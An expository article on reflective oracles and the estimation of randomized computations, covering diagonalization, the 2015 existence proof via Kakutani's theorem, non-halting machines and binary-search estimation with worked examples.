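# Reflective oracles and the estimation of randomized computations

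## Randomized programs, estimators and the value of more time

A reflective oracle is a randomized black box that answers questions about the output probabilities of computer programs, including programs that consult the same black box. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced it in *Reflective Oracles* for game theory. They wanted players to be ordinary programs inside the world they reason about, whereas the classical theory lists players separately, as special objects. Reflective oracles also bear on a question in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Many programs estimate a quantity without computing it exactly, and *Time hierarchy theorems for distributional estimation problems*, a LessWrong post, examines whether programs with more time make better estimates. Both lines of work start from randomized programs (programs that toss coins),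 oracles, and a proof technique from the 1960s that works well for deterministic programs but less well for randomized ones.

### Machines that toss coins

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape, one step at a time, until it halts. A probabilistic Turing machine can also toss coins as it runs. Karpinski and Verbeek, in *On Randomized Versus Deterministic Computation*, describe its possible runs as a tree that branches at every toss. If all paths have the same number of tosses, the probability that the machine accepts an input (halts with the answer 1) is the fraction of paths that accept. They also give every machine a clock that limits each run on an input of length n to at most T(n) steps.

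To solve a yes-or-no problem, such a machine is usually required to have bounded error, which means that it accepts each input with probability either above 3/4 or below 1/4. The exact thresholds hardly matter as long as there is a gap between them, because repeating the run and taking the majority answer can make the error arbitrarily small. A machine that returns the result of one coin toss is a valid program, but it accepts every input with probability 1/2 and so solves no yes-or-no problem. The problems that bounded-error machines can solve within a given running time, as a function of input length, form a time class. Deterministic machines, which toss no coins, have their own time classes.

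### Guessing a number and scoring the guess

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) opens with a bet. A car drives past with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend bets you that the number is composite, at odds of ten to one in your favour. Neither of you can factor it in your head. But primes near a number N have a density of about 1/ln N, here roughly 0.06, and this number is odd and divisible by neither 3 nor 5, which multiplies the chance that it is prime by 2, 3/2 and 5/4. Kosoy and Appel arrive at 22% (nearer 24% without the rounding), which makes the bet worth taking, although you would lose it because 7614829 is 271 × 28099. The 22% reflects a shortage of computing time rather than of information, since the digits alone determine whether the number is prime.

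A distributional estimation problem formalizes this kind of situation. It is a sequence of probability distributions D₁, D₂, D₃, ... over pairs (x, y), whose index n can be read as the input length. The program receives x and has to guess y, here a number between 0 and 1. *Time hierarchy theorems for distributional estimation problems* credits the definition to Vadim (now Vanessa) Kosoy. In Kosoy and Appel's formal version, x determines y through a fixed bounded function, as the digits of the licence plate determine whether it is prime. The post's version lets y vary for a fixed x, as the result of a coin toss would.

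An estimator is any program, with or without coins, that takes x and returns a number in [0,1]. The score of an estimator A at length n is its expected squared error,

E[(A(x) − y)²],

where the expectation runs over the pairs that Dₙ produces and over A's own coin tosses. Lower is better. On the licence plate, where y is 0, a guess of 0.22 costs about 0.05 and a guess of 0.5 costs 0.25.

Squaring the error rewards an estimator for reporting the true probability. Suppose that y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and that the estimator returns q. The expected cost is

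p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

No estimator can change the term p(1 − p), and the other term is zero exactly when q equals p. The same calculation works for a quantity y between 0 and 1 if we replace p with the expected value of y and p(1 − p) with the variance of y.

The score of a randomized estimator splits in a similar way, into the score of its average output plus the variance of its output around that average, so its coin tosses can only make the score worse. Averaging the results of k runs, a fix also mentioned in the discussion under the post, divides that variance by k. How good a randomized estimator can be made therefore depends on its expected output on each x.

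Each estimator has a sequence of scores, one for each n. Estimator A is better than estimator B on a given problem if there is a constant ε > 0 such that B's score exceeds A's by at least ε at every sufficiently large n. A lead that shrinks like 1/n does not meet this standard, and neither does a large lead that appears only at even n. A fast program therefore counts as no worse than a slow one if the gap between their scores approaches zero, even if the fast program never matches the slow one's score.

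Estimation problems suit randomized programs better than yes-or-no problems do. Every program estimates something, even one that returns a single coin toss. For any program that is sure to halt and output 0 or 1, we can ask how likely it is to output 1.

### The deterministic time hierarchy theorem

Machines that don't flip coins can solve more problems when they have more time. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved this in 1965, and later work sharpened the bound. For any time limit f(n) that a machine can compute within that limit, a condition that all the usual functions meet, there is a yes-or-no problem that can be solved in O(f(n) log f(n)) steps but not in o(f(n)) steps, meaning a number of steps that becomes negligible next to f(n) as n grows. For example, some problems can be solved in n² steps but not in n, and others can be solved in n⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps but not in n⁴⁹⁹⁹.

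The proof uses the set H of pairs (M, x) such that the machine M accepts the input x within f(|x|) steps, where |x| is the length of x. A machine can decide whether a pair belongs to H by simulating M on x for at most f(|x|) steps. The simulation takes more steps than M's own run, roughly f³ for a crude simulator and f log f for an efficient one.

Suppose now that some machine K decides membership in H much faster than this, without running M to the end. Specifically, suppose that K takes at most f(n) steps on the pair (M, M) when M's code has length n. We can then use K to build a machine N that takes the code of a machine M, runs K on (M, M) to find out whether M accepts its own code in time, and returns the opposite of K's answer.

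Running N on its own code gives a contradiction. If N accepts, then K rejected the pair (N, N), and since K is always right, N does not accept its own code within the limit. But N did accept within the limit, because it only runs K and reverses the answer. If N rejects, then K accepted the pair, which means that N accepts. Both cases are impossible, so K cannot exist. (N takes slightly longer than K because it has to copy its input, and a careful version of the proof allows for this.) Two copies of a code of length n make an input of length about 2n, so the crude simulator yields a problem that a machine can solve in time f(2n + 1)³ but not in time f(n). The efficient simulator reduces the gap to the logarithmic factor.

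Mathematicians call this diagonalization, after Cantor's proof that the real numbers cannot be listed. In a table with a row for each machine and a column for each machine's code, N outputs the opposite of each entry on the diagonal, so it cannot match any row.

### Proofs that survive an oracle

This argument does not depend on how K works. *Time hierarchy theorems for distributional estimation problems* calls the strategy "very blunt", and complexity theorists can measure that bluntness precisely.

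An oracle is a black box that a machine can consult during a computation. The machine writes down a question and receives the answer at the next step, however hard the answer would have been to compute. A theorem or proof relativizes if it stays valid when every machine has access to the same oracle. The diagonal proof relativizes because, if K, N and the simulator share an oracle, the simulator can pass the simulated machine's questions to that oracle, and every step of the proof remains valid. So the deterministic time hierarchy holds relative to any oracle that computes a fixed function.

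If some oracle makes a claim false, no relativizing proof can establish that claim, because the proof would also apply with that oracle. According to the post, complexity theorists can prove very few separations (results that one class of problems is strictly larger than another) with non-relativizing arguments.

Karpinski and Verbeek construct an oracle A that stores the results of exponentially long computations in a form that only a randomized program can read quickly. For a deterministic machine that runs for 2ⁿ steps on an input x of length n, the oracle holds one entry for each string of 4n bits. It marks more than three quarters of these entries if the machine accepts x, and none otherwise. A randomized program can therefore pick a string at random, look up its entry and get the right answer with probability greater than three quarters. The machines may themselves consult A, but the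 construction avoids circularity because a run of 2ⁿ steps can look at no more than 2ⁿ of the 2⁴ⁿ entries. Karpinski and Verbeek can therefore simulate the run and record its result in entries that no earlier run has looked at.

With the oracle A, randomized programs that never give a wrong answer can do in polynomial time everything that deterministic programs can do in exponential time. Deterministic polynomial time is still strictly weaker than deterministic exponential time, because the deterministic hierarchy theorem relativizes. Randomness can therefore save an exponential amount of time relative to A. Most researchers believe that it saves very little without an oracle, but relativizing methods cannot prove even that randomized polynomial time is weaker than exponential time.

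The oracle A is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer to the same question. Fallenstein and colleagues also allow oracles that answer at random. A program that tosses coins and consults such an oracle is called a probabilistic oracle machine.

### Where the diagonal proof fails

Suppose that K and N from the diagonal proof may toss coins, and that K accepts the pair (N, N) with probability q. N runs K and reverses the answer, so N accepts its own code with probability 1 − q. The original proof reached a contradiction because q had to be 0 or 1, so q and 1 − q always differed. Coin tosses allow q to be 1/2, in which case the two probabilities are equal and there is no contradiction.

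The reversal works against any machine that meets the bounded-error condition on every input, because the condition forbids acceptance probabilities near 1/2. But the diagonal machine has to handle every candidate, and Lu, Oliveira and Santhanam (2021) point out in *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms and the Structure of Probabilistic Time* that it is undecidable whether a candidate meets the condition. They also consider the natural repair, in which the diagonal machine runs a candidate M on M's own code many times, estimates how often it accepts, and outputs 1 if the estimate is below 1/2. If M accepts with probability exactly 1/2, a thousand runs will produce about 500 acceptances, give or take 16, and chance decides whether the estimate falls below 1/2. The diagonal machine's answer then varies from run to run, so it violates the bounded-error condition and is not in the time class it was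 meant to prove larger.

Karpinski and Verbeek called the separation of randomized time classes a fundamental open problem, noting that nobody could separate even linear randomized time from randomized time n^(log n). Lu and colleagues still describe a hierarchy for bounded-error polynomial time as wide open. Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich report in *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) that existing theorems cover only modified versions of the question, in which machines receive one extra bit of advice or some inputs are disregarded.

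An estimator can be applied to any randomized program, because the program doesn't need a stable answer. The reversal still fails if the estimator is randomized too. Let K be a program that estimates the probability that N outputs 1, and let N run K on N's code and output 1 if K's guess is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If K is deterministic, its guess is off by at least 1/2, because any guess below 1/2 makes N output 1 and any other guess makes N output 0. But suppose K guesses 0.49 or 0.51 with equal chance. N runs K with fresh coins, so it outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and both of K's possible guesses are within 0.01 of the truth.

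N can still defeat K if it has exponentially more time. It can then go through every possible sequence of K's coin tosses, compute K's average guess exactly, and base its output on that average, which is a fixed number. The simple argument does not show whether any of the wide range of smaller increases in time would also help, and the enumeration works only if K's randomness comes entirely from coins whose outcomes N can list.

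### Programs that predict one another

N failed because it ran a program that was meant to predict N. Fallenstein and colleagues describe the same circularity in game theory. It can arise when two programs, each with access to the other's source code, play a game such as Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices agree and the other wins if they differ. The obvious way for each program to predict the other's choice is to run the other program. The first program then starts a copy of the second, which starts a copy of the first, and so on without end, so neither program makes a move.

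Faster hardware would not help, because a program that runs another to completion takes at least as many steps as the program it runs, and more if it then uses the result. If two programs ran each other and used the results, each would have to take more steps than the other, which is impossible. Either program could avoid this by stopping after a fixed number of steps and guessing, but its prediction might then be wrong. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, concluded that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

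A halting oracle, which answers whether an ordinary program ever halts, lets a player predict any ordinary opponent, but not an opponent that also has a halting oracle. To predict an ordinary opponent, the player writes a program that runs the opponent and halts only if the opponent outputs 1, then asks the oracle whether that program halts. An opponent with a halting oracle is not an ordinary program, so the oracle's answers do not cover it. A stronger oracle can handle programs that use the halting oracle, but if both players have the stronger oracle, its answers do not cover them either.

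The players need an oracle that answers questions about programs that can call the same oracle. No deterministic oracle can always do this correctly, because a program could ask whether it will itself output 1 and then do the opposite of the answer. Either answer would then be false, for the same reason that K could not be right about N.

Estimating what a program will do thus seems to require running it, so a slow estimator might have a lasting advantage over a fast one at this task. *Time hierarchy theorems for distributional estimation problems* proposes a natural test: draw a random program from among those that finish within some long time limit, and estimate its expected output. An estimator with enough time can run the program repeatedly and average the results, while one with much less time has no evident way to match its accuracy. The post's author thinks that more time "almost certainly"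 helps on some problem of this kind. But a diagonal proof of this would be expected to relativize, and so to hold whatever oracle the programs share. This raises the question of whether more time always gives a better estimator, even when the programs can consult an oracle about one another.

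## The reflective oracle of 2015

Fallenstein and colleagues handle programs that do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts by letting the oracle answer at random, but only on borderline questions, where either answer is acceptable.

### The definition

The definition concerns probabilistic oracle machines whose coins can land heads with any rational probability. The machines take no input, which loses no generality because an input can be written into a program's code. A query (M, p) is the question of whether such a machine M outputs 1 with probability above p, where p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The oracle O returns one bit, O(M, p).

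Suppose for now that M, when it runs with O, halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every such query:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return 0, return 1, or choose between them at random with any odds. The probability that M outputs 1 depends on M's coin tosses and on the answers M gets from O, so O's answers about M must be correct when M itself consults O.

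Calls to the oracle are independent, even when they concern the same pair (M, p), so a program that makes the same borderline query twice may receive a 1 and then a 0. But the probability of a 1 is fixed for each query, so a list of these probabilities describes the oracle completely. The definition doesn't require the probabilities to be computable.

Let C be a program that tosses a fair coin and outputs the result. A reflective oracle always returns 1 on the query (C, 0.49) and always returns 0 on (C, 0.51), but on (C, 1/2) it can return 1 with any probability. For every machine that is sure to halt, the answers switch from 1 to 0 as the threshold passes the machine's probability of outputting 1, so a program can find that probability by binary search. The oracle can answer randomly only when the threshold equals that probability. If the probability is irrational, no rational threshold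 equals it, so every answer about the machine is deterministic.

### The liar machine

The program that asks about itself and does the opposite is easy to write in this notation:

M = 1 − O(M, 1/2).

M asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. (A standard result of computability theory, Kleene's second recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can obtain its own code in order to ask such a question.)

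If the oracle always returns 1 on this query, M always outputs 0, and if it always returns 0, M always outputs 1, so the oracle's answer is wrong in both cases.

If the oracle returns 1 with probability r, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. Any r above 1/2 fails. For example, if r is 0.7, M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, which is below 1/2, so the oracle would have to return 0 every time. Any r below 1/2 fails because M then outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to return 1 every time. If r is 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*.

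The coin can be biased. If M queries the oracle with the threshold 1/3 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning shows that M must output 1 with probability 1/3, so the oracle returns 1 with probability 2/3. In both cases M still outputs the opposite of each answer it gets. This cannot make the oracle wrong, because the oracle's answer concerns M's probability of outputting 1, and M cannot control how the coin falls.

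The liar machine involves only one query, and we found its answer by solving for one number. But a reflective oracle has to satisfy the conditions for all programs at once, and these programs query the oracle about one another in chains and loops. An answer that meets the condition for one program changes the behaviour of others, which may change the correct answers about them. It is not obvious that any assignment of answers meets all the conditions.

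### One assignment for all programs

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an assignment exists. Their proof describes a candidate oracle with two functions. The first, query(M, p), is the probability that the oracle returns 1 on the query (M, p). The second, eval(M), is a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to be the probability that M outputs 1. The values of both functions are arbitrary at the start and may be inconsistent with each other. The proof defines a procedure for revising them and shows that some pair of functions needs no revision.

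The revision of eval looks only one step ahead. A "machine" here includes the current contents of its tapes, so a machine that has taken one step is simply another machine. The new value eval′(M) depends on M's first step:

- If M takes an ordinary deterministic step and becomes N, then eval′(M) = eval(N).
- If M tosses a coin and becomes N with probability c and N′ otherwise, then eval′(M) = c·eval(N) + (1 − c)·eval(N′).
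- If M halts with output 1, then eval′(M) = 1, and if it halts with output 0, then eval′(M) = 0. For any other output, eval′(M) can be any number in [0,1].
- If M puts the query (M′, p) to the oracle, and becomes N₁ on the answer 1 and N₀ on the answer 0, then eval′(M) = q·eval(N₁) + (1 − q)·eval(N₀), where q = query(M′, p).

The revision of query compares eval(M) with the threshold p. If eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1. If eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0. If the two are equal, query′(M, p) can be any number in [0,1].

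The rules leave some values open, so they map each pair (query, eval) to a set of permissible new pairs, written f(query, eval). A fixed point is a pair that belongs to its own set. At a fixed point, eval satisfies the step rules with the primes removed, and query is related to eval as the definition of a reflective oracle requires.

It remains to check that eval at a fixed point gives the output probabilities. For any number of steps T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps. This is trivial for T = 0. If it holds for T and all machines, it also holds for T + 1, because M's probability of outputting 1 within T + 1 steps is a weighted average of its successors' probabilities of doing so within T steps, and eval(M) is the average of the successors' eval values with the same weights. Similarly, 1 − eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 0 within T steps.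 If M halts with probability 1 and always outputs 0 or 1 when it halts, the sum of these two probabilities tends to 1 as T grows, so eval(M) must equal the probability that M outputs 1.

### Why a fixed point exists

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives conditions under which a set-valued map has a fixed point. Fallenstein and colleagues use a version that Ky Fan published in 1952, which also covers infinite-dimensional spaces. Let K be a non-empty, compact and convex set in a locally convex topological vector space (a broad class of spaces that includes infinite products of the real line). Suppose that f assigns to every point x of K a non-empty, closed and convex subset f(x) of K. Suppose also that f has a closed graph, which means that whenever xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y, and every yₙ lies in f(xₙ), y lies in f(x). Then f has a fixed point, which is a point x that lies in f(x).

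A pair (query, eval) is a point with infinitely many coordinates, one for each query and one for each machine, all between 0 and 1. The set K of all such points is an infinite-dimensional cube. It is convex, since the average of two such points also has all its coordinates between 0 and 1. It is also compact, because any product of compact sets is compact (Tychonoff's theorem). There are only countably many machines and rational thresholds, so it is enough to check the closed-graph condition with sequences, as the post *Multibit reflective oracles* notes in its version of the proof. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the topological details of this step and extends the proof to machines with more than two possible outputs.

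Each set f(query, eval) is non-empty, closed and convex, as required. It is non-empty because the right-hand sides of the rules contain only old values, so each rule can be met on its own, and a weighted average of numbers in [0,1] is also in [0,1]. It is closed and convex because the rules either give a new coordinate a single value or allow it any value in [0,1].

To show that the graph is closed, take a sequence of pairs that converges to (query, eval), and from each of their sets pick a new pair, so that the new pairs converge to (query′, eval′). Convergence here means that each coordinate converges separately. The rules for eval′ are equations between sums and products of a few coordinates, so they still hold in the limit. For query′, suppose that eval(M) > p in the limit. Then eval(M) is also above p from some point in the sequence onwards, so the new value for (M, p) is 1 from that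 point on, and its limit is 1, as the rule requires. The case eval(M) < p is symmetrical, and the rule sets no constraint when eval(M) = p. Kakutani's theorem therefore applies, and a reflective oracle exists.

The liar machine shows why the oracle needs random answers. If we write q for query(M, 1/2) and e for eval(M), and treat the whole run of M as one step, the rules become e′ = 1 − q, with q′ = 0 for e below 1/2 and q′ = 1 for e above 1/2. On a graph with e on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical one, the first rule is a line that falls from 1 to 0, and the second is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at e = 1/2. The line passes through the gap in the step. A deterministic oracle could only answer 0 or 1 at e = 1/2. If we picked one of these, the step's graph would not be closed, and if we permitted both, the set of answers {0, 1} would not be convex, since it lacks the numbers in between.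 Randomization adds those numbers, so the step becomes a connected curve with a vertical segment, which the line crosses at q = 1/2.

Convexity holds for these one-step rules, but the outcomes that a program can produce under different oracles need not form a convex set, because a second call multiplies probabilities together. *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles*, a post about oracles and games, describes a program that puts the borderline query (C, 1/2) to the oracle and makes move 3 if the answer is 0. Otherwise it asks again, and makes move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. If the oracle returns 1 half the time, the three moves have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. If it always returns 1, the program always makes move 1. No oracle produces the midpoint of these two outcomes, which is 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. To make move 1 with probability 62.5%,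 the oracle has to return 1 about 79% of the time, which gives move 2 a probability of 16.6% and move 3 a probability of 20.9%. The existence proof avoids this problem by computing eval′ from the old values of query and eval, so that no rule multiplies two values that are still undetermined.

Leike and colleagues note that the proof uses the axiom of choice and is non-constructive, so it gives no way to find the fixed point. They supply a procedure that approximates a reflective oracle in the limit. Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof for suitable finite sets of queries, which obtains the oracle's answers from the Nash equilibria of a game. In the general case, some fixed-point theorem may be unavoidable. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* derives Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Kakutani's generalizes, from the properties of reflective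 oracles. This would be circular as a proof of Brouwer's theorem, but it suggests that the existence of reflective oracles is a claim of similar strength.

### Programs that may never halt

Whether a program halts can depend on the oracle. Let D be a program that repeatedly asks the oracle the borderline query (C, 1/2) until it receives a 1, and then outputs 1. If the oracle returns 1 on this query with probability r > 0, however small, D halts and outputs 1 with probability 1. If r = 0, D runs forever. D's probability of outputting 1 is therefore discontinuous in r at 0.

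This is why the proof needs eval as a separate function. If we calculated the true output probabilities from query at each revision, programs like D would introduce jumps, and the graph would not be closed. The step rules imply only that, at a fixed point, eval(D) = r + (1 − r)·eval(D). For positive r, eval(D) must be 1, and for r = 0, any value of eval(D) satisfies the equation. This removes the jump, but it also lets eval take arbitrary values for programs that do not halt.

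Fallenstein and colleagues accordingly prove a stronger result than the definition requires. Their oracle satisfies two conditions for every machine, whether or not it halts:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

For a machine that is sure to output 0 or 1, these conditions are equivalent to the original ones, since the probability of a 0 is then 1 minus the probability of a 1. For other machines, they leave the oracle's answer open over a range of thresholds. Suppose that M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must return 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but it may give any answer in between. The width of this range is the probability that M gives no output,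 so if M never halts, the range covers the whole interval from 0 to 1.

*Multibit reflective oracles* describes an oracle of this kind as answering as if every machine produced output. The oracle in the existence proof has a single cutoff in the gap, eval(M), and answers 1 below it and 0 above it. Leike and colleagues use a definition with only the two conditions, so an oracle can also return 0 at the threshold 0.35 and 1 at 0.45, or answer at random throughout the gap. Wyeth and colleagues call oracles with a single cutoff "step reflective oracles" to distinguish them from this looser version, under which two binary searches on the same machine can end at different numbers. The two versions agree for machines that halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1.

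Theories of prediction provided the original motive for including non-halting machines. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, in effect picks a random program, with short programs more likely than long ones, and runs it to predict what comes next. Some of these programs loop forever. *Multibit reflective oracles* explains that no oracle could let the predictor screen them out, because a program could query the oracle about whether it will loop and then loop only if the answer is no. If the oracle instead fills in the missing output, screening is unnecessary because every random program has a complete set of probabilities.

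The filling-in is arbitrary, however. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues that it shifts the predictor's probabilities in a way unrelated to how simple the programs are. The paper constructs a related oracle that answers questions only about one universal predictor and adds no probability because of programs that fail to halt. But programs that use this oracle must set a limit on their oracle calls before they produce each bit of output.

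### Many oracles, and no rule for choosing one

Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, and here there are infinitely many. For the coin-tossing program C and any probability p, some reflective oracle returns 1 on (C, 1/2) with probability p.

This follows from a more general form of the existence theorem. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for any oracle O and any set R of queries, there is an oracle that satisfies the reflection conditions on R and behaves like O on all other queries. The proof is the one above, except that the values of queries outside R stay constant during the revision. Wyeth and colleagues apply this result to a group of machines that ask the oracle only about members of the group. They settle on correct answers about these machines and let R consist of all queries about other machines. The theorem supplies the remaining answers. The machines in the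 group receive the same answers as before, so they behave as before, and the answers about them are still correct.

For C the choice of oracle makes no difference to the program's behaviour, because C never consults the oracle. Other programs do change. Take the opposite of the liar, a program that agrees with whatever the oracle returns:

T = O(T, 1/2).

If the oracle always returns 1 on this query, T always outputs 1 and the answer is correct. If it always returns 0, T always outputs 0 and the answer is again correct. If it tosses a fair coin, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which makes a random answer acceptable. Any other probability of returning 1 fails, as it did for the liar. Reflective oracles exist for all three cases, so the probability that T outputs 1 is undefined until the oracle is specified.

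Machines that never halt leave the oracle even more freedom. Wyeth and colleagues observe that, because the missing output can be anything, every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, although no single oracle works for all of them. A reflective oracle can even store the solution to the halting problem. Given a list of programs L₁, L₂, L₃, ... that all run forever without consulting the oracle, the oracle can return 1 on (Lₖ, 1/2) if the k-th ordinary program halts and 0 if it does not. The reflection conditions do not constrain these answers, so the extension theorem yields a reflective oracle that contains them. Leike and colleagues prove that reflective oracles are not halting oracles, in the sense that no single program can decide halting with every reflective oracle, which is consistent with some reflective oracles containing the solution.

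*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves open whether its own oracle, which answers a narrower range of questions, gives rise to a unique predictor. Choosing a particular reflective oracle of the 2015 kind requires an additional criterion. For games, *cooperative oracles introduction* proposes preferring oracles whose outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. The criterion only chooses among fixed points, so the programs still follow their code and the oracle still has to answer correctly about their outputs.

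## Estimating an expected output by binary search

A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that output 0 or 1, but an estimator can return any number between 0 and 1. A program can still use the oracle to find an estimator's expected output by first turning the estimator into a machine that outputs 0 or 1.

### From an estimator to a yes-or-no machine

Let A be an estimator that halts with probability 1, and let x be an input. The machine B runs A on x, obtains a number v, and then outputs 1 with probability v and 0 otherwise. B needs no input of its own, because its code contains both A's code and x. If A always returned the same v, B would output 1 with probability v. If A is randomized, we average over its runs:

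P(B outputs 1) = E[A(x)].

For example, if A returns 0.2 on half of its runs and 0.8 on the other half, B outputs 1 with probability ½ · 0.2 + ½ · 0.8 = 0.5.

Fallenstein and colleagues write the last step of B as flip(v). Their machines have coins of every rational bias, which is enough because any number A can write in finitely many digits is rational. A machine with only fair coins can toss one coin for each binary digit of v, count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and stop at the first toss that differs from the digit. It then outputs that digit of v. This takes two tosses on average. A comment under *Time hierarchy theorems for distributional estimation problems* uses the same conversion to compare estimators with randomized programs for yes-or-no problems.

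The conversion discards the spread of A's results. For example, an estimator that always returns 0.5 and one that returns 0 or 1 with equal chance are converted into machines that output 1 with the same probability. This loses nothing useful, because the spread only makes an estimator's score worse.

### The search

Write μ for E[A(x)]. The search keeps a lower bound lo and an upper bound hi, and works as follows:

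1. Set lo = 0 and hi = 1.
2. Set m = (lo + hi)/2 and put the query (B, m) to the oracle.
3. If the answer is 1, set lo = m. If the answer is 0, set hi = m.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the oracle has answered k queries, then return (lo + hi)/2.

At every stage, lo ≤ μ ≤ hi. This is true at the start. Suppose it is true before some query. If μ were less than m, the oracle would return 0 with certainty, so an answer of 1 means that μ is at least m, and m is a valid lower bound. Similarly, an answer of 0 means that μ is at most m, and m is a valid upper bound. If μ equals m, both bounds are valid, so the search stays correct whichever answer the oracle returns.

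Each query halves the interval. After k queries its length is 2⁻ᵏ, and its midpoint differs from μ by at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. No other method can guarantee a smaller error with k yes-or-no answers, because the answers can lead to at most 2ᵏ different estimates, and some number in [0, 1] is always at least 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ away from all of them.

At most one answer in a search is random. The oracle can answer randomly only when m equals μ, and m then becomes an end of the interval, so the search never uses it as a threshold again. A random answer is possible only if μ is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. For any other μ, every search with the same number of queries returns the same estimate.

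### Three programs and four queries

Suppose first that μ is 0.3. Four queries narrow the interval as follows:

| Threshold | Answer | New interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | [0, 0.5] |
| 0.25 | 1 | [0.25, 0.5] |
| 0.375 | 0 | [0.25, 0.375] |
| 0.3125 | 0 | [0.25, 0.3125] |

The estimate is the midpoint, 0.28125, which is off by 0.01875. With four queries, the error is guaranteed to be at most 1/32, or 0.03125. The answers 0, 1, 0, 0 are also the first four binary digits of 0.3, and more queries would give more digits.

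If μ is exactly 1/2, the first query is borderline and the oracle may return either answer. If it returns 1, the interval becomes [0.5, 1], the remaining three answers are all 0, and the search ends in [0.5, 0.5625] with the estimate 0.53125. If it returns 0, the remaining answers are all 1, and the search ends in [0.4375, 0.5] with the estimate 0.46875. Two searches on the same program can therefore give different estimates, but both are off by exactly 1/32, so the bound holds.

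The third program, N, runs the four-query search on its own code and outputs 1 if the estimate is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If the first answer is 1, all later intervals lie in [0.5, 1], so the estimate is above 1/2 and N outputs 0. If the first answer is 0, the estimate is below 1/2 and N outputs 1. N always outputs the opposite of the first answer, like the liar machine, so it must output 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle therefore answers the first query with 0 or 1 with equal probability, and N's estimate of its own expected output is equally likely to be 0.46875 or 0.53125.

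Both estimates are within 1/32 of the true expected output, even though N always does the opposite of what its estimate suggests. With six queries, the two possible estimates are about 0.492 and 0.508, similar to the guesses of the program K, which the diagonal argument did not rule out.

Cutoffs other than 1/2 also work, but the accuracy of the search then affects what the program does. Suppose that N outputs 1 if its four-query estimate is below 0.3, and 0 otherwise. The possible estimates nearest to 0.3 are 0.28125 and 0.34375, whose intervals meet at 5/16 (0.3125). If N output 1 with probability above 5/16, its estimate would be at least 0.34375 and it would always output 0. If the probability were below 5/16, N would always output 1. So the probability must be exactly 5/16, and the oracle's random answer comes at the fourth query. With k queries, the probability is the multiple of 2⁻ᵏ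 nearest to 0.3, so it approaches 0.3 as k grows.

### What the search costs

The search needs log₂(1/ε) − 1 queries, rounded up to a whole number, to guarantee an error of at most ε. For an error of at most 0.01, it needs 6 queries.

A program also spends time writing its queries. In the model that Wyeth and colleagues use, a machine writes each query on a separate oracle tape and then enters a special state, and its next step depends on the answer. A query contains the code of B, which consists of A's code, the input x and a few fixed instructions, together with the threshold, which has at most k binary digits. If A's code has length |A| and the input has length |x|, writing k queries from scratch takes roughly k(|A| + |x| + k) steps. If the oracle tape keeps its contents between queries, the machine can write B once and then, before each new query, correct the last digit of the threshold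 and add another. This reduces the total to roughly |A| + |x| + k steps.

A's running time does not appear in either formula. Wyeth and colleagues note that their version of the search uses only the machine's description and never simulates the machine. For a fixed estimator and accuracy, the search takes time proportional to the length of the input, even if A itself needs exponentially many steps. This has large consequences for time classes.

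The obvious alternative is to run A many times and average the results. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often such an average misleads. If n independent results all lie between 0 and 1, their average misses the expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). To keep this below 5%, it is enough to choose n ≥ ln(40)/(2ε²), which gives the following comparison:

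| Error | Oracle queries | Runs of A, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 185 |
| 0.01 | 6 | about 18,400 |
| 0.001 | 9 | about 1.84 million |
| 0.000001 | 19 | about 1.84 trillion |

Reducing the error tenfold takes three or four more queries in the binary search, but a hundred times as many runs when sampling. Hoeffding's bound can overstate the number of runs needed. If A's output is a fair coin toss, the normal approximation suggests that about 9,600 runs are enough for an error of 0.01, and an estimator whose results hardly vary needs far fewer. But for any estimator whose results vary, the number of runs grows like 1/ε². Each run also takes as long as A does, and an unlucky sample can miss by more than ε, whereas the bound for the binary search holds with certainty.

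Sampling fails when programs estimate one another, because programs that run each other never finish. The search avoids this because it only writes down the other program's code. Unlike the search, though, sampling works on an ordinary computer, which has no reflective oracle.

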